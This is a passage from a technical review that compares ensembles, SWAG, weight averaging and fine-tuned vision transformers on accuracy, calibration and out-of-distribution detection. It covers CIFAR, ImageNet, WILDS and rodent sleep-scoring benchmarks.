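| Stronger data augmentation | 79.8% | 0.766 |
| 600 epochs | 82.5% | 0.782 |
| Learning-rate warm-up and label smoothing | 84.2% | 0.830 |
| Ensemble of five | 85.3% | 0.840 |

Every step, including the ensemble, improved both accuracy and detection. The steps before the ensemble raised AUROC by 0.134 in total, and the ensemble added 0.010. The ensemble's members were trained on bootstrap samples, so it isn't a standard deep ensemble.

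*ICONIC-444* (2026) lowered accuracy by removing training data. OOD detection fell too, most sharply for near-OOD and far-OOD images. Images with little resemblance to the known classes became harder to detect only after much larger cuts to the training data. Like the TinyImageNet steps, this is stronger evidence than a correlation between unrelated networks, because the experimenters deliberately changed one thing.

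### Why the two might be linked

One explanation is that detectors confuse difficult familiar images with unfamiliar ones. AUROC is an average over ID images, so it splits exactly into a part for the images that the network classifies correctly and a part for those it gets wrong. With accuracy $a$,

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured AUROC separately against correctly classified and misclassified images for 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. With softmax confidence as the score, AUROC averaged 0.907 against the correctly classified images and 0.677 against the misclassified ones. If those averages stayed fixed, raising accuracy from 76% to 80% would raise overall AUROC by 0.009.

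The size of this effect depends on the detector. For nearest-neighbour distance, the two values were 0.891 and 0.840, so the same improvement in accuracy would add only 0.002. For GRAM, a detector based on correlations between features in many layers, both were 0.897, so higher accuracy wouldn't help in this way.

Vaze and colleagues propose another explanation, based on how training changes the length of a network's feature vectors. Consider a two-class network with logits (2, 0), where the first class is correct. Its loss is 0.127. Doubling the length of the feature vector doubles the logits to (4, 0) and lowers the loss to 0.018. If the second class is correct instead, doubling the length raises the loss from 2.127 to 4.018. Training therefore lengthens the feature vectors of images the network classifies well and shortens those of images it classifies poorly.

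In a test with six CIFAR-10 classes, the feature vectors of known classes grew much longer during training than those of unknown classes. A stronger classifier may widen this difference. The difference also helps explain why scores based on logits, such as energy, can detect unfamiliar images better than softmax confidence.

Vaze and colleagues also argue that more accurate networks should be better calibrated, so their low confidence should be a better sign of an unknown class. This part of the argument is weaker, because Guo and colleagues found that modern networks were more accurate than older ones but much worse calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and detection is evidence against the claim that better detection lowers accuracy, but we can infer little from it about NLL or calibration.

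### The most accurate networks

The link between accuracy and detection weakens among the most accurate classifiers. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) reports rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.73 between accuracy and detection AUROC across most difficulty levels. Among the most accurate fifth of the networks, the correlations fell to between 0.34 and 0.43. In that group, detection AUROC correlated more strongly, at 0.54 to 0.77, with how well a network's confidence separated its correct answers from its mistakes.

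Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern. AUROC rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy for weak and average networks. Above about 75% accuracy, the results were more scattered and the pretraining data mattered more.

These comparisons mix networks of different designs and sizes. Krumpl and colleagues tested only ResNet-50s, each trained on ImageNet with a different recipe, using 21 detectors and eight OOD datasets. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard recipe, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above 76.2%, the correlation was −0.08.

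This is weak evidence for a trade-off. A correlation of −0.08 explains less than 1% of the variation in ranks, and it is distinguishable from zero only because the study has so many measurements. The rising part is also less general than it looks, because most of the low-accuracy networks came from adversarial training, which trades accuracy for robustness.

Some training recipes that raise accuracy make some detectors less effective. Mixup, CutMix (which pastes part of one image into another) and similar strong regularisation compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. As accuracy rose above the baseline, detection performance fell clearly with SCALE and ReAct, two methods that modify a network's activations, but hardly changed with GRAM. The interaction between recipe and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in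 AUROC, more than either did alone.

So an accuracy gain from a new training recipe may not transfer to detection. But the study includes no ensembles, and an ensemble raises accuracy without changing how its members are trained. There is no obvious reason why ensembling would compress their features the way mixup does.

### Forcing members to disagree

The best evidence that diversity can cost accuracy comes from Abe and colleagues, who rewarded ensemble members for disagreeing. One version of their training loss shows how mild the change can be. Let $L_{\text{mem}}$ be the members' average loss and $L_{\text{ens}}$ the loss of their averaged prediction. The difference between the two measures disagreement, and adding $\gamma$ times this difference to the usual loss gives

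$$L = (1+\gamma)\,L_{\text{mem}} - \gamma\,L_{\text{ens}}$$

Ordinary independent training has $\gamma = 0$. A negative $\gamma$ rewards disagreement, and at $\gamma = -0.9$ the loss puts a weight of 10% on the members and 90% on the ensemble. This setting lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, even though the ensemble is what the user wants to improve. At $\gamma = -0.5$, the drop was 0.4 points.

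Penalising disagreement between ensemble members did little harm to large networks. Of 149 large-network ensembles trained with this penalty, 74% performed as well as or better than with ordinary training, and the large-network ensemble with the lowest NLL was trained with a penalty. But the penalty made 56% of 82 small-network ensembles worse. Abe and colleagues found similar patterns for NLL, the Brier score and ECE, so forcing large networks to disagree harms more than their accuracy.

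Abe and colleagues did not measure OOD detection, so their experiments don't establish a trade-off with it. They use "out-of-distribution performance" to mean accuracy on new images of the known classes, which followed the same pattern as ordinary accuracy. Forcing ensemble members to disagree may therefore hurt in-distribution performance without improving detection. Results from the last-layer ensembles of Gillis, Spadon and colleagues support this possibility, since penalizing correlated heads too strongly worsened both near-OOD detection and calibration.

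SWAG adds disagreement without changing the training loss to push members apart, and its samples stay in regions that the weights passed through during training. This may be why adding SWAG to a large ensemble barely affects accuracy.

The results also give no reason to avoid independent random starts. These increase disagreement without making any member worse.

### Weight averaging trained for OOD detection

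SWA gives every snapshot the same weight. Shinohara and Aizawa (2026), in *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether learning the weights of the average could improve detection. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs and saved a snapshot after each one. They then ran trainable weight averaging for another 50 epochs, using the ordinary classification loss to learn how much each selected snapshot should contribute.

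Their new method adds a correction to this. Earlier work had linked overconfidence on unfamiliar images to the strongest component of a layer's weight matrix. The method works as follows:

1. Take the final layer's weight matrix from each snapshot and find its largest singular value $\sigma$, with singular vectors $u$ and $v$.
2. Form the component $\sigma u v^\top$, which has rank 1, and place it in a vector $r_m$ that is zero for all other weights.
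3. Learn one coefficient for each snapshot $w_m$ and another for each component $r_m$.

The final network has the weights

$$w^* = \sum_m \alpha_m w_m - \sum_m \beta_m r_m$$

Training can thus weaken the dominant component without weakening the rest of the snapshot. It produces a single network, so prediction takes no more compute than usual.

The table gives accuracy and the AUROC averaged over three OOD datasets (SVHN, textures and photographs of places). Fine-tuning means 50 more epochs of ordinary training. The models in the last three rows were also trained with outlier exposure, which adds a separate set of unfamiliar images during training.

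| Method | Outlier images | Accuracy | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | No | 73.94% | 0.742 | 0.789 |
| Trainable averaging | No | 72.55% | 0.737 | 0.763 |
| Corrected averaging | No | 75.04% | 0.762 | 0.802 |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 73.94% | 0.764 | 0.805 |
| Trainable averaging | Yes | 69.94% | 0.746 | 0.783 |
| Corrected averaging | Yes | 72.69% | 0.789 | 0.831 |

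Without outlier images, accuracy and detection moved together. Plain trainable averaging was worse than fine-tuning on all three measures, and the corrected version was better on all three. The drop in accuracy from plain averaging is surprising because SWA usually raises accuracy. The choice of snapshots may explain the drop, since the range that worked best for detection was the first 100 epochs, before the first learning rate cut, whereas SWA averages networks from late in training.

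Training on outlier images, rather than averaging weights, seems to lower accuracy. Adding these images raised the corrected average's AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images by about 0.03 but lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points. In OpenOOD v1.5's comparison on CIFAR-10, outlier exposure had by far the best near-OOD detection but was half a point less accurate than ordinary training.

The comparison with fine-tuning under outlier exposure is less certain. Fine-tuning has an accuracy of 73.94% both with and without outlier images. An exact match would be surprising because outlier exposure changes the training loss, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. The tables also don't report variation between training runs, NLL, or ECE.

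The gain in detection also depends on the score used. With Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, the AUROC on SVHN without outlier images was 0.712 for fine-tuning, 0.841 for plain trainable averaging and 0.663 for the corrected version. The corrected version was the most accurate of the three networks but the worst at detecting SVHN images by this score, although it was the best by confidence and by energy.

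## Pretrained models and data beyond the standard test sets

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks trained from random weights on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. In practice, people often take a network pretrained on a large image collection and fine-tune it (continue training it) on their own images. Ensembles of fine-tuned image classifiers usually still beat single ones, even when all members start from the same pretrained weights. There is much less evidence on SWAG in this setting, particularly for vision transformers.

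### Why fine-tuned members resemble each other

Pretraining a large network is so expensive that its developers usually release only one set of weights. All members of an ensemble built from that network start with those weights, so they differ mainly in the random initial weights of their new output layers and the order of their training images. *Ex Uno Pluria* (2024) points out that such networks often stay in the same loss basin, whereas networks trained from separate random starts usually end up in different basins.

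The variance formula for the Brier score shows what this could cost. Let $P$ be the variance in predictions due to the choice of pretrained network, and $F$ the variance that fine-tuning adds. For $M$ members,

$$\text{separate pretraining:}\quad \text{Brier}_\infty + \frac{P + F}{M} \qquad\qquad \text{shared pretraining:}\quad \text{Brier}_\infty + P + \frac{F}{M}$$

Suppose $P$ is 0.03 and $F$ is 0.01. A single network is then 0.04 above the limit. Five separately pretrained members reduce this gap to 0.008, but five members with shared pretraining reduce it only to 0.032, and adding more members cannot bring it below 0.03. If $P$ is small, sharing the pretrained weights adds little to the gap.

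Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, found that ensembles improved when their members explored the shared basin more widely, but got worse when the members left it and lost the benefits of pretraining.

### Ways to restore variety

The most direct remedy is to start from several pretrained networks. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) considers networks pretrained with different random seeds, on different parts of a large dataset, or at different sizes. The method ranks the available networks by how well a nearest-neighbour classifier works on their features, and usually keeps the best 15. Fine-tuning each with four learning-rate schedules gives 60 candidate ensemble members. With little training data, this produced better ensembles than varying only the fine-tuning, but the method requires a large pool of pretrained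 networks.

Giving each member its own output layer takes much less compute, but as with other last-layer ensembles, the members differ little if the rest of the network is frozen. Gillis, Spadon and colleagues trained 32 output layers on the frozen features of a small Wide ResNet. A penalty that forced their weight vectors apart cut the average cosine similarity from about 0.96 to 0.03, but near-OOD AUROC rose only from 0.746 to 0.771.

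One can also change how strongly each member uses the directions that the network learned in pretraining. Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, split each pretrained weight matrix into its singular vectors, $U$ and $V$, and its singular values. All members share the frozen vectors, but each member $m$ learns its own singular values $\Sigma^{(m)}$:

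$$W^{(m)} = U\, \Sigma^{(m)} V^\top$$

Each member's values start about 1% away from the pretrained ones, and training drives them further apart. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, an extra member needs 768 singular values and 768 offsets, compared with about 590,000 weights for a full copy. Prediction still takes one forward pass per member.

### Vision transformers

Turkoglu and colleagues fine-tuned small vision transformers pretrained with DINO or DINOv2, two methods that need no labels. The table compares a single network with a deep ensemble of four, whose members presumably started from the same published weights.

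| Data | Accuracy, single | Accuracy, ensemble | NLL, single | NLL, ensemble | ECE, single | ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers (102 classes) | 86.3% | 91.5% | 0.56 | 0.33 | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.1% | 85.4% | 0.65 | 0.50 | 6.2% | 3.9% |
| Textures (47 classes) | 60.2% | 65.4% | 1.56 | 1.32 | 11.6% | 7.6% |
| Pet breeds (37 classes) | 81.4% | 89.2% | 0.61 | 0.43 | 8.6% | 13.3% |

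The ensemble improved accuracy and NLL on all four datasets, so its members evidently differed enough for averaging to help. Calibration got worse on the pet breeds, where training lasted only about 200 steps. The ensemble was 89.2% accurate there, so overconfidence alone could account for an ECE of at most 10.8%. Its ECE was higher, so at least some of its predictions must have been underconfident, and fitting a temperature after averaging would probably help.

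For OOD detection, Turkoglu and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data, CIFAR-10 as out-of-distribution data, and softmax confidence as the score. LoRA-Ensemble, another method they compared, freezes the pretrained weights and gives each ensemble member small trainable corrections.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 78.6% | 0.74 | 5.3% | 0.750 |
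| Single network | 82.1% | 0.65 | 6.2% | 0.766 |
| Single network, singular values only | 82.6% | 0.57 | 1.1% | 0.776 |
| BatchEnsemble | 82.9% | 0.57 | 2.9% | 0.788 |
| Deep ensemble | 85.4% | 0.50 | 3.9% | 0.792 |
| Singular value ensemble | 85.6% | 0.47 | 2.1% | 0.816 |
| LoRA-Ensemble | 88.2% | 0.37 | 1.1% | 0.828 |

The seven methods rank in exactly the same order by accuracy and AUROC, so there is no sign here that better detection comes with lower accuracy. Their ranking by ECE is different. Full fine-tuning also isn't always the best way to build an ensemble, since two methods that kept most of the pretrained weights fixed did better than the deep ensemble.

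*Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (Gabetni, Curci and colleagues, 2025) tested a deep ensemble of three members, each pretrained and fine-tuned separately. The networks were ViT-B/16 transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. The paper's proposed method, Hydra Ensembles, makes three copies of one trained transformer, removes a different set of attention heads (the parallel units that combine information across an image) from each copy, fine-tunes the copies and merges them into one network.

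| Data | Method | Accuracy | NLL | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Single network | 80.7% | 0.71 | 0.844 | 50.3% |
| ImageNet | LoRA-Ensemble | 80.7% | 0.71 | 0.842 | 50.6% |
| ImageNet | Deep ensemble | 82.2% | 0.65 | 0.855 | 46.9% |
| ImageNet | Hydra Ensemble | 80.9% | 0.74 | 0.863 | 47.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Single network | 92.2% | 0.25 | 0.855 | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LoRA-Ensemble | 92.1% | 0.26 | 0.858 | 40.2% |
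| CIFAR-100 | Deep ensemble | 93.5% | 0.22 | 0.861 | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Hydra Ensemble | 92.1% | 0.28 | 0.894 | 36.4% |

The deep ensemble again improved accuracy, NLL and detection. The ImageNet accuracies match Lafage and colleagues' ViT-B/16 results to two decimal places, so the two papers probably evaluated the same networks and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

The Hydra Ensemble does show a trade-off. It had a higher AUROC than a single network and about the same accuracy, but its NLL was worse on both datasets. The AUROC comparison is somewhat biased in its favour, because this version used validation data aimed at uncertainty to choose which heads to keep.

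LoRA-Ensemble barely differed from a single network here, although it was the best method on CIFAR-100 in Turkoglu and colleagues' tests. The networks and training recipes differ too much to say why. These differences also make it impossible to tell how much separate pretraining adds, since neither paper compares it with shared pretraining on the same network.

Pretraining also makes it less clear what counts as unfamiliar. ImageNet-21K has many more classes than the standard 1,000, so pretraining on it may already have included some of the classes that the benchmark treats as unknown.

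Neither paper tests SWAG. Jordahn and colleagues found the trade-off when they added SWAG to large ensembles of image classifiers trained from scratch, and it remains untested on fine-tuned vision transformers.

### Whether disagreement disappears in large models

Even separately trained networks may disagree less as they get larger. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that a large network already acts as an ensemble because its layers average over many units. This internal averaging would then remove most of the differences between the members of an ensemble of such networks.

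An explicit ensemble of four networks illustrates the effect. Suppose two networks give the first of two classes a probability of 0.99 and the other two give it 0.01. Their mutual information is 0.637. If the networks are grouped into two pairs, each with one network of each kind, both pairs predict (0.5, 0.5), so the mutual information between pairs is zero.

In general, the disagreement among all the networks splits exactly into two parts. If $Y$ is the predicted class, $G$ the group and $J$ the network within it, then

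$$I(Y; G, J) = I(Y; G) + I(Y; J \mid G)$$

The first term on the right is disagreement between groups, and the second is disagreement within them. As the groups grow, their average predictions converge and the first term goes to zero. Predictive entropy doesn't change with the grouping, because the overall average stays the same. In the example it is 0.693 either way.

Kirsch tested this by dividing 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, mutual information on SVHN images shrank and its AUROC for detecting them fell modestly. Larger groups also meant fewer groups, which slightly confounds the result because it lowers the upper limit on mutual information from 2.303 for 24 single networks to 0.693 for two groups. A small regression experiment avoids this by always using ten groups, and disagreement still shrank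 as each group grew from one network to 64.

The evidence that single large networks behave the same way is weaker. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten simple networks on MNIST digits and varied their layer width. Wider networks disagreed less at about the same accuracy, as the hypothesis predicts, but their AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing rose slightly. Even when disagreement is small, it can be higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. Similarly, the mutual information of Turkoglu and colleagues' singular value ensemble was much lower than the deep ensemble's, but it rose by a factor of 3.4 from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 images, compared with 3.2 for the deep ensemble.

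Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden ensemble from a single network. He trained ten masks for the widest MNIST network, each keeping a different part of the weights while still classifying the digits well. The resulting networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained ones of the same width. However, their predictive entropy was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original network's entropy.

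For pretrained ImageNet classifiers, the method skipped the last averaging step, so each region of the image gave its own prediction. With ResNets, rejecting images on which the regions' predictions disagreed improved accuracy and NLL more than rejecting by the original network's entropy, but made calibration worse. After temperature scaling, the advantage remained only among images with low uncertainty.

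These experiments are consistent with the hypothesis but, as Kirsch acknowledges, don't prove it. A network can contain ten useful subnetworks without averaging their predictions in normal use. The results are mainly a reason to be careful with mutual information when building an ensemble from large models. They don't suggest that averaging stops helping, and the vision transformer ensembles above did improve.

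### Camera traps, satellite images and cells

Standard benchmarks create a shift by corrupting images or swapping datasets. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, instead used WILDS, a collection of datasets in which the shift arises from how people gathered the data. Three of its image classification tasks involved fine-tuning:

| Dataset | Task | What changes in the test images | Network |
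|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 182 animal species in camera-trap photos | Camera locations | ResNet-50 |
| FMoW | 62 types of building and land use in satellite images | Years | DenseNet-121 |
| RxRx1 | 1,139 genetic treatments in cell images | Experimental batches | ResNet-50 |

The classes stay the same, so these tests measure accuracy and calibration under shift, not detection of unknown classes. On iWildCam, Seligmann and colleagues used macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and weights rare and common species equally. On FMoW, they evaluated each method in the world region where it did worst.

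The calibration measure in these experiments is a signed version of ECE, which subtracts confidence from accuracy in each bin without taking the absolute value. Negative values mean overconfidence and positive values mean underconfidence. Errors in opposite directions can cancel. If half the predictions are overconfident by 10 points and the other half underconfident by 10, ECE is 10% and the signed version is zero. The two versions nearly always had about the same magnitude here, because most classifiers erred in only one direction.

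All the ensemble members started from the same pretrained network, with only their last layers initialized differently. Deep ensembles were still clearly more accurate and better calibrated than single networks. MultiSWAG, which adds SWAG to an ensemble, was among the most accurate methods but improved only slightly on deep ensembles. On iWildCam, a single SWAG solution was about as accurate as a deep ensemble, though this didn't hold on every dataset.

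SWAG's effect on calibration was less consistent. It made single networks better calibrated, but MultiSWAG was more overconfident than the deep ensemble. Jordahn and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-100, where adding SWAG to a large ensemble increased its underconfidence. An ensemble of well-calibrated SWAG solutions may therefore still be poorly calibrated.

No method came close to solving distribution shift. In the worst FMoW region, all of them were overconfident by roughly 20 to 55 percentage points.

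Another method in the comparison trained several networks jointly and pushed their weights apart. It did no better than a single network on iWildCam, and Seligmann and colleagues suspect that this drove the networks away from the good pretrained solution. The result fits the finding that leaving the shared basin hurts performance.

On two text datasets, ensembles of fine-tuned DistilBERT language models had essentially no advantage over single models, possibly because all members converged to the same solution.

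The evaluation also adds SWAG to the earlier comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a single SWAG solution came closer to the HMC predictions than a deep ensemble did, and MultiSWAG came closer still. This supports MultiSWAG as an approximation to the posterior, but HMC itself does poorly on corrupted images, so being close to it isn't necessarily an advantage there.

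### Sleep recordings from other laboratories

The sleep-scoring study by Sørensen and colleagues tests SWA, SWAG, deep ensembles, MultiSWA and MultiSWAG on real distribution shift, and reports both ordinary performance and OOD detection. It uses time series rather than images, and its networks classify each four-second window of a rodent's brain and body signals as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep.

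Sørensen and colleagues trained two network designs, U-Sleep and CNN-GRU, from scratch on 169 day-long recordings from ordinary mice and used 36 more for the in-distribution test. Each ensemble had ten members. The five outside cohorts contain 50 recordings. One cohort consists of mice with narcolepsy, and the other four come from other laboratories; one of those four consists of rats. In the table, "outside" means the average over the five cohorts.

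| Network | Method | F1, ID | F1, outside | NLL, ID | NLL, outside | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Sleep | Single network | 89.7% | 76.0% | 0.186 | 0.481 | 0.72 |
| U-Sleep | SWA | 91.5% | 78.0% | 0.141 | 0.435 | 0.80 |
| U-Sleep | SWAG | 91.7% | 79.2% | 0.138 | 0.376 | 0.82 |
| U-Sleep | Deep ensemble | 91.7% | 82.1% | 0.142 | 0.299 | 0.81 |
| U-Sleep | MultiSWA | 91.9% | 82.2% | 0.133 | 0.315 | 0.83 |
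| U-Sleep | MultiSWAG | 91.9% | 82.5% | 0.133 | 0.311 | 0.83 |
| CNN-GRU | Single network | 90.5% | 77.1% | 0.161 | 0.423 | 0.75 |
| CNN-GRU | SWA | 91.7% | 77.2% | 0.135 | 0.396 | 0.84 |
| CNN-GRU | SWAG | 91.8% | 78.8% | 0.137 | 0.361 | 0.83 |
| CNN-GRU | Deep ensemble | 91.3% | 79.7% | 0.141 | 0.347 | 0.81 |
| CNN-GRU | MultiSWA | 91.9% | 77.7% | 0.133 | 0.382 | 0.85 |
| CNN-GRU | MultiSWAG | 91.9% | 78.9% | 0.136 | 0.352 | 0.84 |

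All five methods improved on the single network in every column, so better detection didn't reduce ordinary performance. On familiar recordings, one SWAG solution did as well as a deep ensemble of ten. On the outside cohorts, the deep ensemble did better, especially with U-Sleep. Some of the differences are uncertain, because U-Sleep's F1 on the outside cohorts had a 95% interval of ±4.4 points over five training runs.

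Sampling around the SWA mean helped more on the outside cohorts than on familiar data. With U-Sleep, it lowered NLL by 0.003 on familiar recordings and by 0.059 on outside ones. Temperature scaling lowered the single network's NLL on the outside cohorts by only 0.021, so a general reduction in confidence doesn't explain the gains.

MultiSWAG had the best average NLL rank across all cohorts and both networks, at 4.4, compared with 6.1 for MultiSWA and 6.7 for the deep ensemble. But the deep ensemble had the lowest average NLL on the outside cohorts for both networks, so the best method overall depends on how one combines the results.

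The methods that best detected unfamiliar recordings did not make the best predictions on them. With CNN-GRU, MultiSWA had the highest detection AUROC, but on the outside cohorts it was less accurate than the deep ensemble and had a higher NLL. Two older sleep-scoring programs, Spindle and Somnotate, detected outside recordings better than any of the ensembles, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.86, but their NLLs on those recordings were much worse, at 0.676 and 0.863.

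These AUROC values aren't comparable with those for images. Each score is the average entropy over a whole day, or about 21,600 windows, which removes most of the noise from individual predictions. An image classifier usually has to score each image separately.

The ensembles were no better than the single U-Sleep network at finding windows on which two human scorers disagreed. The single network's AUROC was 0.76, and SWAG and the ensembles scored between 0.75 and 0.77. Disagreement between people may come mostly from ambiguous signals, which averaging more networks can't make clearer. Splitting predictive entropy into its aleatoric and epistemic parts didn't consistently help either.
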